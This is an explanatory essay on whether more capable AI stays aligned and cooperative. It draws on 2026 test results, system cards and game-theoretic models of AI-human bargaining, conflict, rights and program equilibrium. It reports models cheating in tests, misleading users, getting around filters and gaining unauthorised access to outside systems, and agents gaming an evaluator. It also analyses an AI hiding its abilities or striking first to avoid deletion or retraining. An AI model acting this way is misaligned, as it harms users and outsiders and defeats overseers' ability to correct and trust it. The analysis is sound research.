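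Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. Such accidents can still harm users, for example by deleting their files, but test-time compute can reduce random errors. Averaging E independent answers leaves bias unchanged and divides variance by E. In the example of the agent that fails one time in ten, averaging nine runs would reduce the error from 0.10 to 0.02, and no number of runs could reduce it below 0.01. Averaging works for answers to a question but not for actions the agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

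Rare but purposeful misbehaviour looks random on this measure. An agent that fails one time in ten scores 0.9 for incoherence even if it takes the forbidden action for the same reason each time. This weakness can't explain all the results, since larger models made fewer errors on easy questions, yet their incoherence on those questions fell.

Another limit Hägele and colleagues acknowledge is that they used tasks with known right answers, where they believe the models' training goals matched what people wanted. If a developer trains a model towards the wrong goal, more capability may remove random errors and make the model pursue that goal more reliably. For example, a shopping agent trained to maximise sales would not become better for shoppers by becoming more coherent.

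### Staged tasks and audits in 2026

In some of AISI's cybersecurity tests, models search simulated computer systems for hidden strings of text, under rules that limit how they can do it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often models used prohibited actions or unintended shortcuts. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. Among Anthropic's, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. The rate did not rise steadily from one OpenAI model to the next, and with samples of about this size, the differences among the three could easily be due to chance.

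Anthropic's automated behavioural audit scores a model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model scored better overall than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 was also much more capable than Opus 4.8. It behaved recklessly less often, but it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5.

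Anthropic also monitored how Opus 5 behaved when its own staff used it. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to enter a service without permission. An early version guessed common passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service. The model did these things to finish the user's task, but they broke rules that protected the user or others.

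Opus 5 sometimes misled the user directly during training. Anthropic searched more than a million training transcripts and found a surprising number in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one its reasoning had reached. Someone relying on its advice would not easily notice.

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, improved on these results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it had the best audit scores of any model the company has tested and took far fewer actions that were hard to reverse or outside its set limits. In about 2,000 scenarios, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its instructions 85 per cent less than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's figure in Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda*.

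Better behaviour towards users does not guarantee better behaviour towards everyone else, because a more cooperative model may also help a user attack someone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of coding and computer use without the usual extra safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than the other models tested, but also refused malicious requests least often.

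These results suggest that greater capability does not necessarily lead to worse behaviour, but they depend on tests that Anthropic designed and ran on its own products. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the reassuring conclusions about an earlier model went beyond the evidence, though it does not claim that the model was unsafe.

A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Opus 5 expressed that suspicion less often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic couldn't say why, and a model might suspect a test without writing that it does. The audit also had little coverage of settings with several agents, a limitation that Mythos 5 recommended acknowledging when Anthropic asked it to review a draft of the assessment. Internal reports had suggested that Opus 5 could pass on claims from agents it directed without checking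 them.

### Fewer failures can still mean more harm

Anthropic's published ratings of misalignment risk rose during 2026 even as its models' audit scores improved. In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rated that model's risk as "very low" but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic also rated Opus 5's risk as very low, though higher than that of models released before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low" in August, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeated it on 1 September. Three weeks later, Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Opus 5.5 despite the model's record audit scores.

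The ratings and the scores measure different things. An audit mostly measures how often a model misbehaves, while a risk rating also has to consider how much damage it could do. As a rough formula,

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure.

Suppose an older agent fails at one task in 1,000 and each failure costs $10. A newer agent fails at only one in 10,000, but each failure costs $1,000 because the agent controls bank accounts and servers. The newer agent fails a tenth as often, yet the expected cost of failure is 10 cents per task, up from 1 cent with the older agent. If people also give the newer agent more tasks, the total cost rises further.

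Anthropic used similar reasoning about one of its safeguards. When filters flag certain requests to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This made the combined system slightly less aligned on some measures, because Opus 4.8 had worse audit scores. Anthropic still considered the combination safer than Opus 5 alone, since Opus 4.8 is less capable and could do less damage.

The rating rose in August to reflect greater uncertainty after incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. The models had been given a hacking task and told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The incidents harmed outsiders who had no part in the test.

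Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as these four. That is about one case in 120 million transcripts, but in most of them the model probably had no chance to attack a real system, so this rate doesn't show how often a model attacks when it can. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three of the four cases, or about one in 47,000.

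OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and in September OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better in another simulation, with 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. A newer model can be safer in one setting and more dangerous in another, so a single overall rate isn't enough to judge which model is the better partner.

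There is also no agreed way to turn such findings into a rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively accepts Anthropic's "low" rating for the later Mythos 5.2, but argues that small changes in these assessments depend on "vibes". Anthropic lists as one limitation of its August report that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, good behavior by earlier models would be weak evidence of how the next one will behave.

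### Spending compute on better behaviour

Developers can also use compute to correct bad tendencies. The large differences between developers' models suggest that training affects behaviour at least as much as size does. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this corrective work.

The researchers chose ten failures, several of which directly affect users, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and hiding uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small open model. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model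 or train on the test questions.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five safety tests. For a test with a maximum score of 1, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved was

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that made a model more honest on two tests but no better on a third would therefore get no credit. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

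For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure and length. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over, so a developer who trains against a single measure may improve the score without fixing the behaviour.

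The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants were paid $150 an hour.

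As Chen and colleagues point out, this comparison favours the agents. The agents could see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the human researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. The agents' low cost is more convincing than their win over the humans, because it lets a developer try far more methods than people could.

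In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to improve the alignment of an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the model might do less well on problems the audit did not cover.

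Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from the cheating attempts, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

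The approach also needs a test for each failure, and researchers can't write one for a failure they haven't noticed. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make every attempt to fix them slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

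## Whether stronger AI still gains from cooperating with people

If alignment falls behind capability, people could face an AI that is very good at pursuing its own ends. It would cooperate only while cooperation served those ends better than the alternatives. As it grew stronger, it would find more ways to manage without people, and people would have less time left to stop it.

### When the AI can manage alone

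In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested AI keeps cooperating if the probability of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P). P is the AI's outside option, the payoff it gets each round once cooperation breaks down. P should rise as the AI learns to do for itself what it used to need people for. T is 3 and R is 2 throughout the table.

| AI's payoff without cooperation (P) | Continuation probability it requires |
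|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.8 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.00 |

At P = 2, no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile for the AI, because it does as well alone as with people and can gain an extra point by defecting first. The people's threshold stays at 0.5, so they may still want to cooperate when the AI does not. For example, with a continuation probability of 0.8 and P = 1.8, the AI expects 10.2 points from defecting and 10 from cooperating.

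People could keep the AI cooperating by giving it some of their points. At P = 2 and a continuation probability of 0.8, the AI needs 2.2 points per round to keep cooperating. If people give it 0.2 of their own 2 points, they keep 1.8, still much more than the 1 they would get without cooperation. So a stronger AI may keep cooperating but on worse terms for people, much as the stronger agents in the bargaining experiments took a larger share.

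More compute raises the threshold if it increases what the AI can get alone faster than what it can get with people. If compute doubled every payoff, the threshold would stay at 0.5. An AI that proves theorems may not need anybody, but one that designs drugs may need hospitals and patients however clever it becomes.

### When people expect to lose power

So far the AI's power has stayed constant during the game. If its power is growing, people may prefer a conflict now to a bargain that the AI can rewrite later. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this as a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but the side gaining strength cannot bind itself to keep the deal.

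Suppose people and an AI divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. People have a 0.8 probability of winning a conflict that starts in the first period, but only 0.2 in the second. If there is a conflict, each side loses 0.1 per period, and its share of the prize is fixed at its probability of winning when the conflict starts.

If people start a conflict now, they expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in each period, or 1.4 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole prize today and 0.3 in the next period, because the AI could then get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting and will accept no less. Their best peaceful total is therefore 1.3. Conflict gives them 0.1 more, but it leaves the AI with only 0.2 and wastes 0.4 of the combined prize.

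A deal that gave people 1 today and 0.5 in the next period would be better than conflict for both people and the AI, and the AI would agree to it today. But once its odds had improved, the AI could get 0.7 by fighting instead of the agreed 0.5, and people can foresee this.

Conflict between people and an AI could be as simple as people deleting or retraining it, which developers can easily do to today's models. An AI that expected this would have a reason to hide its growing abilities or strike first. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that earlier writers on AI risk neglected the possibility that an AI would come to see people as a threat to its existence.

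The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose the same contest lasts four periods. If people's odds drop from 0.8 to 0.2 after the first period and stay there, people do better by fighting immediately, which gives them a total of 2.8, than by keeping the peace, which gives them at most 1.9. If the odds instead fall in steps to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the AI ends up just as strong, but people no longer prefer to fight, because a bargain that the AI never gains by breaking can give them 3.0.

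The philosopher Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. Goldstein expects commitment problems to be especially likely because AI capabilities may jump suddenly. Humans and AIs may also lack focal points, which are obvious limits that both sides could recognize, as countries recognize borders.

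He also expects the two sides to misjudge each other's strength. Suppose a conflict would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and the winner would take the rest. If each side correctly believes it has an even chance, each expects 40 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent to bargain over. If both overrate their chances at 65 per cent, each expects 52 per cent, and no division can satisfy them both. This kind of mistake is plausible because capabilities are hard to measure and researchers cannot easily interpret what goes on inside a model.

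Goldstein's remedies include better measurement, a cap on capability improvements, AI designed to resemble people, and a role for AI in democratic institutions. Better measurement seems the easiest to defend, since it would reduce misjudgement by either side. A cap would address the commitment problem more directly, but each developer would gain by exceeding it while the others complied, so the developers would themselves face a social dilemma.

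### Giving the AI something to lose

A different approach is to make peace more valuable. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AGIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. The proposal is about safety and does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

They start with an AI that has no rights and whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. The owner gains by replacing an AI that shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals with one that shares 80 per cent. Once replaced, the AI cannot pursue its goals, so it gains by resisting. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to remove the other for good. Each cell below gives the AI's payoff first and people's second.

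| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition does not encourage cooperation, because a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate. Threatening to punish the AI does not help either, since it already expects its owner to shut it down.

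Salib and Goldstein show that a right not to be deleted solves the problem only for some payoffs. With the numbers above, the law could limit how badly people treat an obedient AI so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a mutual attack, and people prefer using it to leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split would work, because the AI needs at least 1,000 to obey and people need at least 3,000 to go along, a total of 4,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because every improvement in the AI's treatment comes out of their own payoff.

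An AI and people can both gain from small contracts, which courts can enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for time on somebody's computers. In the model, each such trade earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the winner would face no court afterwards.

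That total leaves out the possibility that the relationship ends early or that later gains count for less. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were necessary, but more trades can compensate only if the discounting is slight. If each trade counts for δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.99, the series is worth 300, so no number of trades would reach 5,000.

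The proposal could still work despite this, because trades may be frequent. If a year's delay reduces the value of a gain by a tenth, and the two sides make 10,000 trades a year, the series is worth about 285,000. But the argument depends on how large and frequent the trades are compared with what an attacker could seize.

Cooperation also depends on trust. Even when trade is worth more than an attack, a side that expects to be attacked does better to attack too, since that earns it 1,000 instead of 0. If future trade is worth 6,000, each side must think the other is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile. If it is worth 50,000, about 2 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI legal rights would help by showing it that people intend to trade.

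They support the general idea with evidence about human groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The evidence is relevant, but it comes from groups with similar abilities, neither of which was on its way to doing all of the other's work better and faster.

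### Whether trade survives a shift in power

Salib and Goldstein claim that rights to trade avoid the commitment problem because they create new value. The two-period example shows that this works only if trade remains valuable after power has shifted. Suppose peaceful trade adds 0.05 to each side's payoff in both periods. The AI still requires 0.7 in the second period, but there is now 1.1 to divide, so people can keep 0.4. Their best peaceful total rises to 1.45, above the 1.4 they get from conflict. If trade stops in the second period because the stronger AI has no further use for people, their total is only 1.35, and they do better by fighting.

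In the vaccine example, the AI is also paid in compute, which it could use to become stronger. People who foresaw this would face the commitment problem again. To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would make their other rights conditional on not using their wealth to become more dangerous. Those limits work only while people can detect and punish violations.

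They concede that rights would make no difference to an AI that could overpower humanity while losing almost nothing. But they argue that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, with weapons that left the world's resources intact and worked before people could destroy those resources out of spite. They argue that a less powerful AI would still lose something by fighting.

That may be enough for peace, but it does little to settle the terms. Take an AI that has a 95 per cent chance of winning a conflict that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. It expects to get 76 per cent of the original total by fighting, so, leaving trade aside, it would accept peace only if it got at least that much. People expect 4 per cent from fighting, so under peace they could end up with anything from 4 to 24 per cent. Peace on those terms would be better than war but still very bad for people.

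### What people would still have to sell

An AI that outperformed people at every task could still gain by hiring them. This follows from the principle of comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why countries trade. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by performing it.

Suppose an AI's chips earn $50 an hour doing research. Using them to run a robot that checks a rack of servers would take two hours and so cost $100 in lost research. A technician needs five hours for the same check and could earn $10 an hour elsewhere, so she gives up $50. The robot is faster, but both sides are better off if the AI pays her between $50 and $100 to do the check.

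An AI that can copy itself has enough time but may run short of chips. People do not need chips to live, so hiring them frees chips for better uses. But if electricity limits the AI, and people use more of it than a robot would to do the same job, hiring them wastes electricity. Salib and Goldstein accept that in this case the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI might remove the shortage, for instance by making nuclear fusion work.

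They also argue that a more capable AI would generally gain more from trade, because its time on the chips would be worth more. In the example, if research were worth $100 an hour instead of $50, the AI would pay up to $200 for the check. But if a better robot needed the chips for only half an hour, the AI would pay no more than $25 at the original research value, and the technician would earn more elsewhere. More capability makes human work more valuable to the AI only if the AI improves faster at its own best work than at the work people do.

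### Wages capped by the cost of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to pay when compute can do every kind of economically valuable work and the amount of compute keeps growing. If one more unit of compute adds A to output, and replacing a person's work takes α units, nobody will pay that person more than

A × α.

In the server example, A is $50 and α is 2, which gives the $100 limit. Restrepo includes physical work, with compute controlling the machines. He also includes work that depends on human contact, and assumes that enough compute could make up for its absence, so a therapist would simply have a high α.

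Restrepo shows that compute eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, his term for tasks that would hold back everything else if they did not grow. Compute grows while the number of people stays roughly fixed. If people alone produced the energy, for example, energy would soon become a bottleneck, and using compute there too would become worthwhile. AI and people therefore would not divide bottleneck work the way two trading countries might each specialise. Other work, perhaps hospitality or live performance, may stay in human hands, but only because it pays less than the cost of the compute needed to replace it.

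If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute and H is the amount of compute that would replace everybody's work. Take A = 1 and H = 100. When Q is 100, output is 200 and wages make up half of it. When Q reaches 9,900, output is 10,000, but wages are still 100 in total, or 1 per cent.

This need not make workers poorer than they are now. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always withdraw from the AI economy and produce things in the old way. The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers also need land or energy, they have to compete with the AI economy for them, although Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of both. The argument also assumes that nobody stops workers from withdrawing or takes what they own, which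 is uncertain when one side is much stronger.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss Restrepo's paper alongside the argument that an AGI would keep people around because its own time is valuable. The formula supports only part of that argument, because people find work but their employers gain nothing by hiring them. People receive exactly what their work saves, so with Q at 9,900, the owners of the compute earn 9,900 whether or not anybody else works.

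This result depends on competition between the owners of compute, which pushes wages up to the limit. A single AI that controlled all the compute could pay the technician $60 and keep $40 of the saving. It would then have a reason to stay on good terms with her, but only because it was paying her less than her work was worth to it. The total it could save this way would never exceed 100, however large Q became, and the land, energy and chips that people own could easily be worth more to it.

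Before compute has spread to all bottleneck work, human skills are scarcer and trade is worth more. According to Restrepo, wages adjust gradually as this period ends if a shortage of compute was delaying automation, but they can drop suddenly if the delay came from missing algorithms and someone finds the last one. A sudden drop would be more dangerous because people would lose much of their bargaining power before they could agree on new terms, as they would after a sudden change in the odds of winning a conflict.

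### When the owners hold the income

An AI cannot currently own anything, so whatever it earns belongs to the company or person that runs it. Restrepo therefore expects most income in an AGI economy to go to the owners of compute. The bargain would then be between those owners and everyone who lives mainly from work.

An owner whose chips can do all the work has a better outside option when bargaining with workers, just as a self-interested AI would. Perfect alignment with the owner would leave that advantage in place and ensure only that the AI used its strength for the owner's benefit. In the example with 9,900 units of compute, a tax of 5 per cent on the owners' income would raise 495, almost five times as much as all wages combined. How an economy like this shared the income from compute would matter far more to most people than whether they could still find a job. Restrepo mentions that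 this income could be shared through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource.

Ownership also complicates the case for AI rights. Salib and Goldstein say that giving AIs contract rights would not make people poorer. That may be true of people as a group, but a company that now keeps everything its AI produces would have to let the AI keep some of it. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to resist this unless the law requires it. Their model cannot show this conflict because it treats all people as one player.

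### If the AI is not one selfish player

The model also treats all AIs as one player. Salib and Goldstein defend this by arguing that copies of the first AGI might share the same goals and coordinate. But in Anthropic's experiment, copies with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other's work. If many AIs had different owners and goals, some would lose valuable customers in another AI's attack on people and might help prevent it. Pricing agents, however, have learned to cooperate at their customers' expense, so having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any would protect people.

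In a forum discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant finds it plausible that a powerful, unified agent with no concern for people would try to take control. If the agent is less unified or has some concern for people, the participant considers the outcome hard to predict. That seems right, and this uncertainty applies to reassuring models as much as to alarming ones.

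Outside enforcement would also make cooperation worthwhile, even in a single round with T = 3 and R = 2, if a court fined the AI more than 1 point for defecting against a cooperative person. This works only if the AI cannot escape the fine, so it helps most while the AI is weaker than the authorities who collect it.

Of these models' assumptions, self-interest makes the most difference, and tests have not established that it describes current AI systems. Suppose an AI counts each point that a person gets as half a point for itself. Cooperating with a cooperative person is then worth 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 to it, the same as defecting. If it values the person's points any more than that, it will cooperate even in a single round, with no threat of retaliation or prospect of future trade. This calculation does not depend on the AI's outside option, so the AI could become far stronger without losing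 its reason to cooperate.

The same degree of concern would prevent the conflict in the two-period example. In the second period, fighting would be worth 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.75 to the AI, and so would an even split of the prize. People could therefore keep 0.5 instead of 0.3, which would raise their best peaceful total to 1.5 and make conflict a mistake. But the AI's concern would prevent conflict only if people had good reason to believe it was real, and an AI that was pretending to care would also try to convince them.

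## Commitments and institutions that sustain cooperation

If an AI could bind itself to cooperate, people would not have to judge whether it cared about them. A binding commitment changes what each side gains by defecting, so it can work even between parties that care only about themselves. Extra compute can help by letting an agent check what another agent has committed to do. The agent can then safely cooperate in a one-off deal where a less capable agent would have to defect.

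The most extreme form of checking is for each side to read the other's program. Contracts, reputation systems and other institutions require less from the parties, and researchers have recently compared several of them on language models.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied games, played only once, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's source code before choosing a move. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects.

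In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Two players who both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself get 2 each. If one player switches to a program with different code, the other's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This pair of programs is called a program equilibrium. The idea is older than its name, since *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to a 1984 paper.

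Checking whether two programs have identical code takes almost no computation, but it is a fragile basis for cooperation. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the programs would defect if one copy contained an extra comment, or if one player wrote in C++ and the other in Python. Agents from different companies will hardly ever have identical code. To cooperate with an unfamiliar program, an agent must predict what that program will do, which takes more computation.

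### Cooperation by proof

Critch's program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one shorter than k characters, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This result is hard to guess because each copy seems to need the other to cooperate first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, all of them at first gave the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

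Let p be the statement that the two copies cooperate. If p has a proof of fewer than k characters, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. Anyone can prove this implication from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" can also prove p. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof. Critch showed that a version of it still holds with a limit, because the proof's length grows only about as fast as the number of digits in k. The proof is therefore shorter than k characters once k is large enough.

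Unlike Tennenholtz's program, FairBot can cooperate with a program written differently, as long as that program also cooperates when it finds a proof that its partner will. FairBot also can't be exploited. If the other program defects, no valid proof of its cooperation exists, so FairBot defects too.

Here, extra computation makes cooperation possible, but only if both programs have enough of it. If one program's limit is too low for it to prove anything, it defects. The other program, however powerful, can't prove that its partner will cooperate, so it defects too.

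More computation also doesn't favour cooperation under every rule. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a more trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When k is large, two copies of it defect against each other, because each finds such a proof and defects in response, which makes the proofs' conclusions true. When the trusting program meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects, however long they search.

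The main practical obstacle is the search. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, so a program can't try them all. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, and they worked out what the programs would do without running them. Agents based on Claude wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of machine-checked proofs in about two months. Better AI may therefore make this kind of reasoning easier, but these programs were only a few lines long. Proving anything about a large neural network's output may be impossible, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

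### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what another program will do by running it. But the other program may respond by running the first, which runs the second again, and so on forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this loop with a program that sometimes cooperates without running the other program.

Suppose the program cooperates outright with probability 0.05, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. If both players submit this program, each program starts a chain of simulations. Every run has a 0.05 chance of ending the chain, so a chain has 1/0.05 = 20 runs on average, counting the first. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that move, and so on back to the real game, so both programs always cooperate and each player gets 2.

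A program that always defects meets cooperation 5 per cent of the time and defection 95 per cent of the time. Its expected payoff is

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1,

so its owner would do better to submit a program that cooperates. Oesterheld compares the method to tit-for-tat in a repeated game, with a simulation taking the place of the previous round.

The less often a program cooperates without checking, the better protected it is, but the more computation it needs. The table shows the number of runs per player when both players submit the program.

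| Chance of cooperating unchecked | Average runs | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 |

The first few runs provide most of the protection. Twenty runs take little compute for a short program, but they could take a lot if each one involved a large model reasoning for several minutes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program can also cooperate with a proof-based program, which has a different design.

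Simulation is harder in larger groups. With three players, each run has to simulate two others, so it starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new runs on average. After ten levels, about 600 would be running at once, and the number would usually keep growing. Cooper and colleagues call this a "hydra of simulations". They designed programs that sustain a much wider range of outcomes, but showed that simulation can achieve everything Tennenholtz's approach does only if the programs share a source of random numbers.

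Simulation also depends on the other program being unable to tell a simulated game from the real one. A language model that could tell them apart could cooperate in the simulated game and defect in the real one, just as a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

### When one party is a person

Critch calls access to each other's source code "an extreme scenario for two humans, but trivial for computer systems". A person dealing with an AI has no source code to share. The AI can study the person's past behavior, but the person can still change their mind without the AI seeing it.

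Duclaux and colleagues prove that such hidden changes remove the benefit of reading programs. If both players can change what they will do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this holds even if only one player can do so. A person whose change of mind stays hidden gains 1 by defecting, and an AI that expects this will defect too.

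One remedy is for the person to move first and for the AI to commit to copying the person's move. The person then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and the AI doesn't need to predict anything. A promise always to cooperate would not work, because the person would get 3 by defecting. The person must still trust the AI to follow the copying rule, and publishing a neural network's billions of parameters would not show that it will.

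The person could instead act through a simple program that the AI could read. That would solve the AI's problem, but the person would have to fix their choices in advance and trust the program to carry them out. For most dealings, a contract or a reputation is more realistic than readable code.

### Four institutions for language models

*CoopEval* tested four ways of making cooperation worthwhile. Six language-model set-ups, instructed to maximise their own points, played the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times.

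The first institution is repetition. After each round, the same players have a 0.8 probability of meeting again, and they can retaliate when they do. The models can see the last three rounds.

Under the reputation mechanism, players change partners every round and see their new partner's record. In theory, everyone can start in good standing, lose it by defecting against a partner in good standing, and cooperate only with those who still have it. To apply this rule, a player has to know whether a partner's past defection was a betrayal or a justified punishment, so one version of the test also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

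Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party that has published its plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player. The table shows a player's payoff under this plan.

| Own choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
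| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player delegates too.

A contract changes the payoffs by making players pay each other for certain moves. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator has to pay them 1.5 points. Cooperating then earns more than defecting whether the other player cooperates (2 versus 3 − 1.5 = 1.5) or defects (1.5 versus 1). Both players have to agree to the contract in advance. Tewolde and colleagues cite work by Jackson and Wilkie showing that players who can each promise payments on their own will not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

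The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all voted, and they played under the winning proposal. A contract took effect only after the players accepted it.

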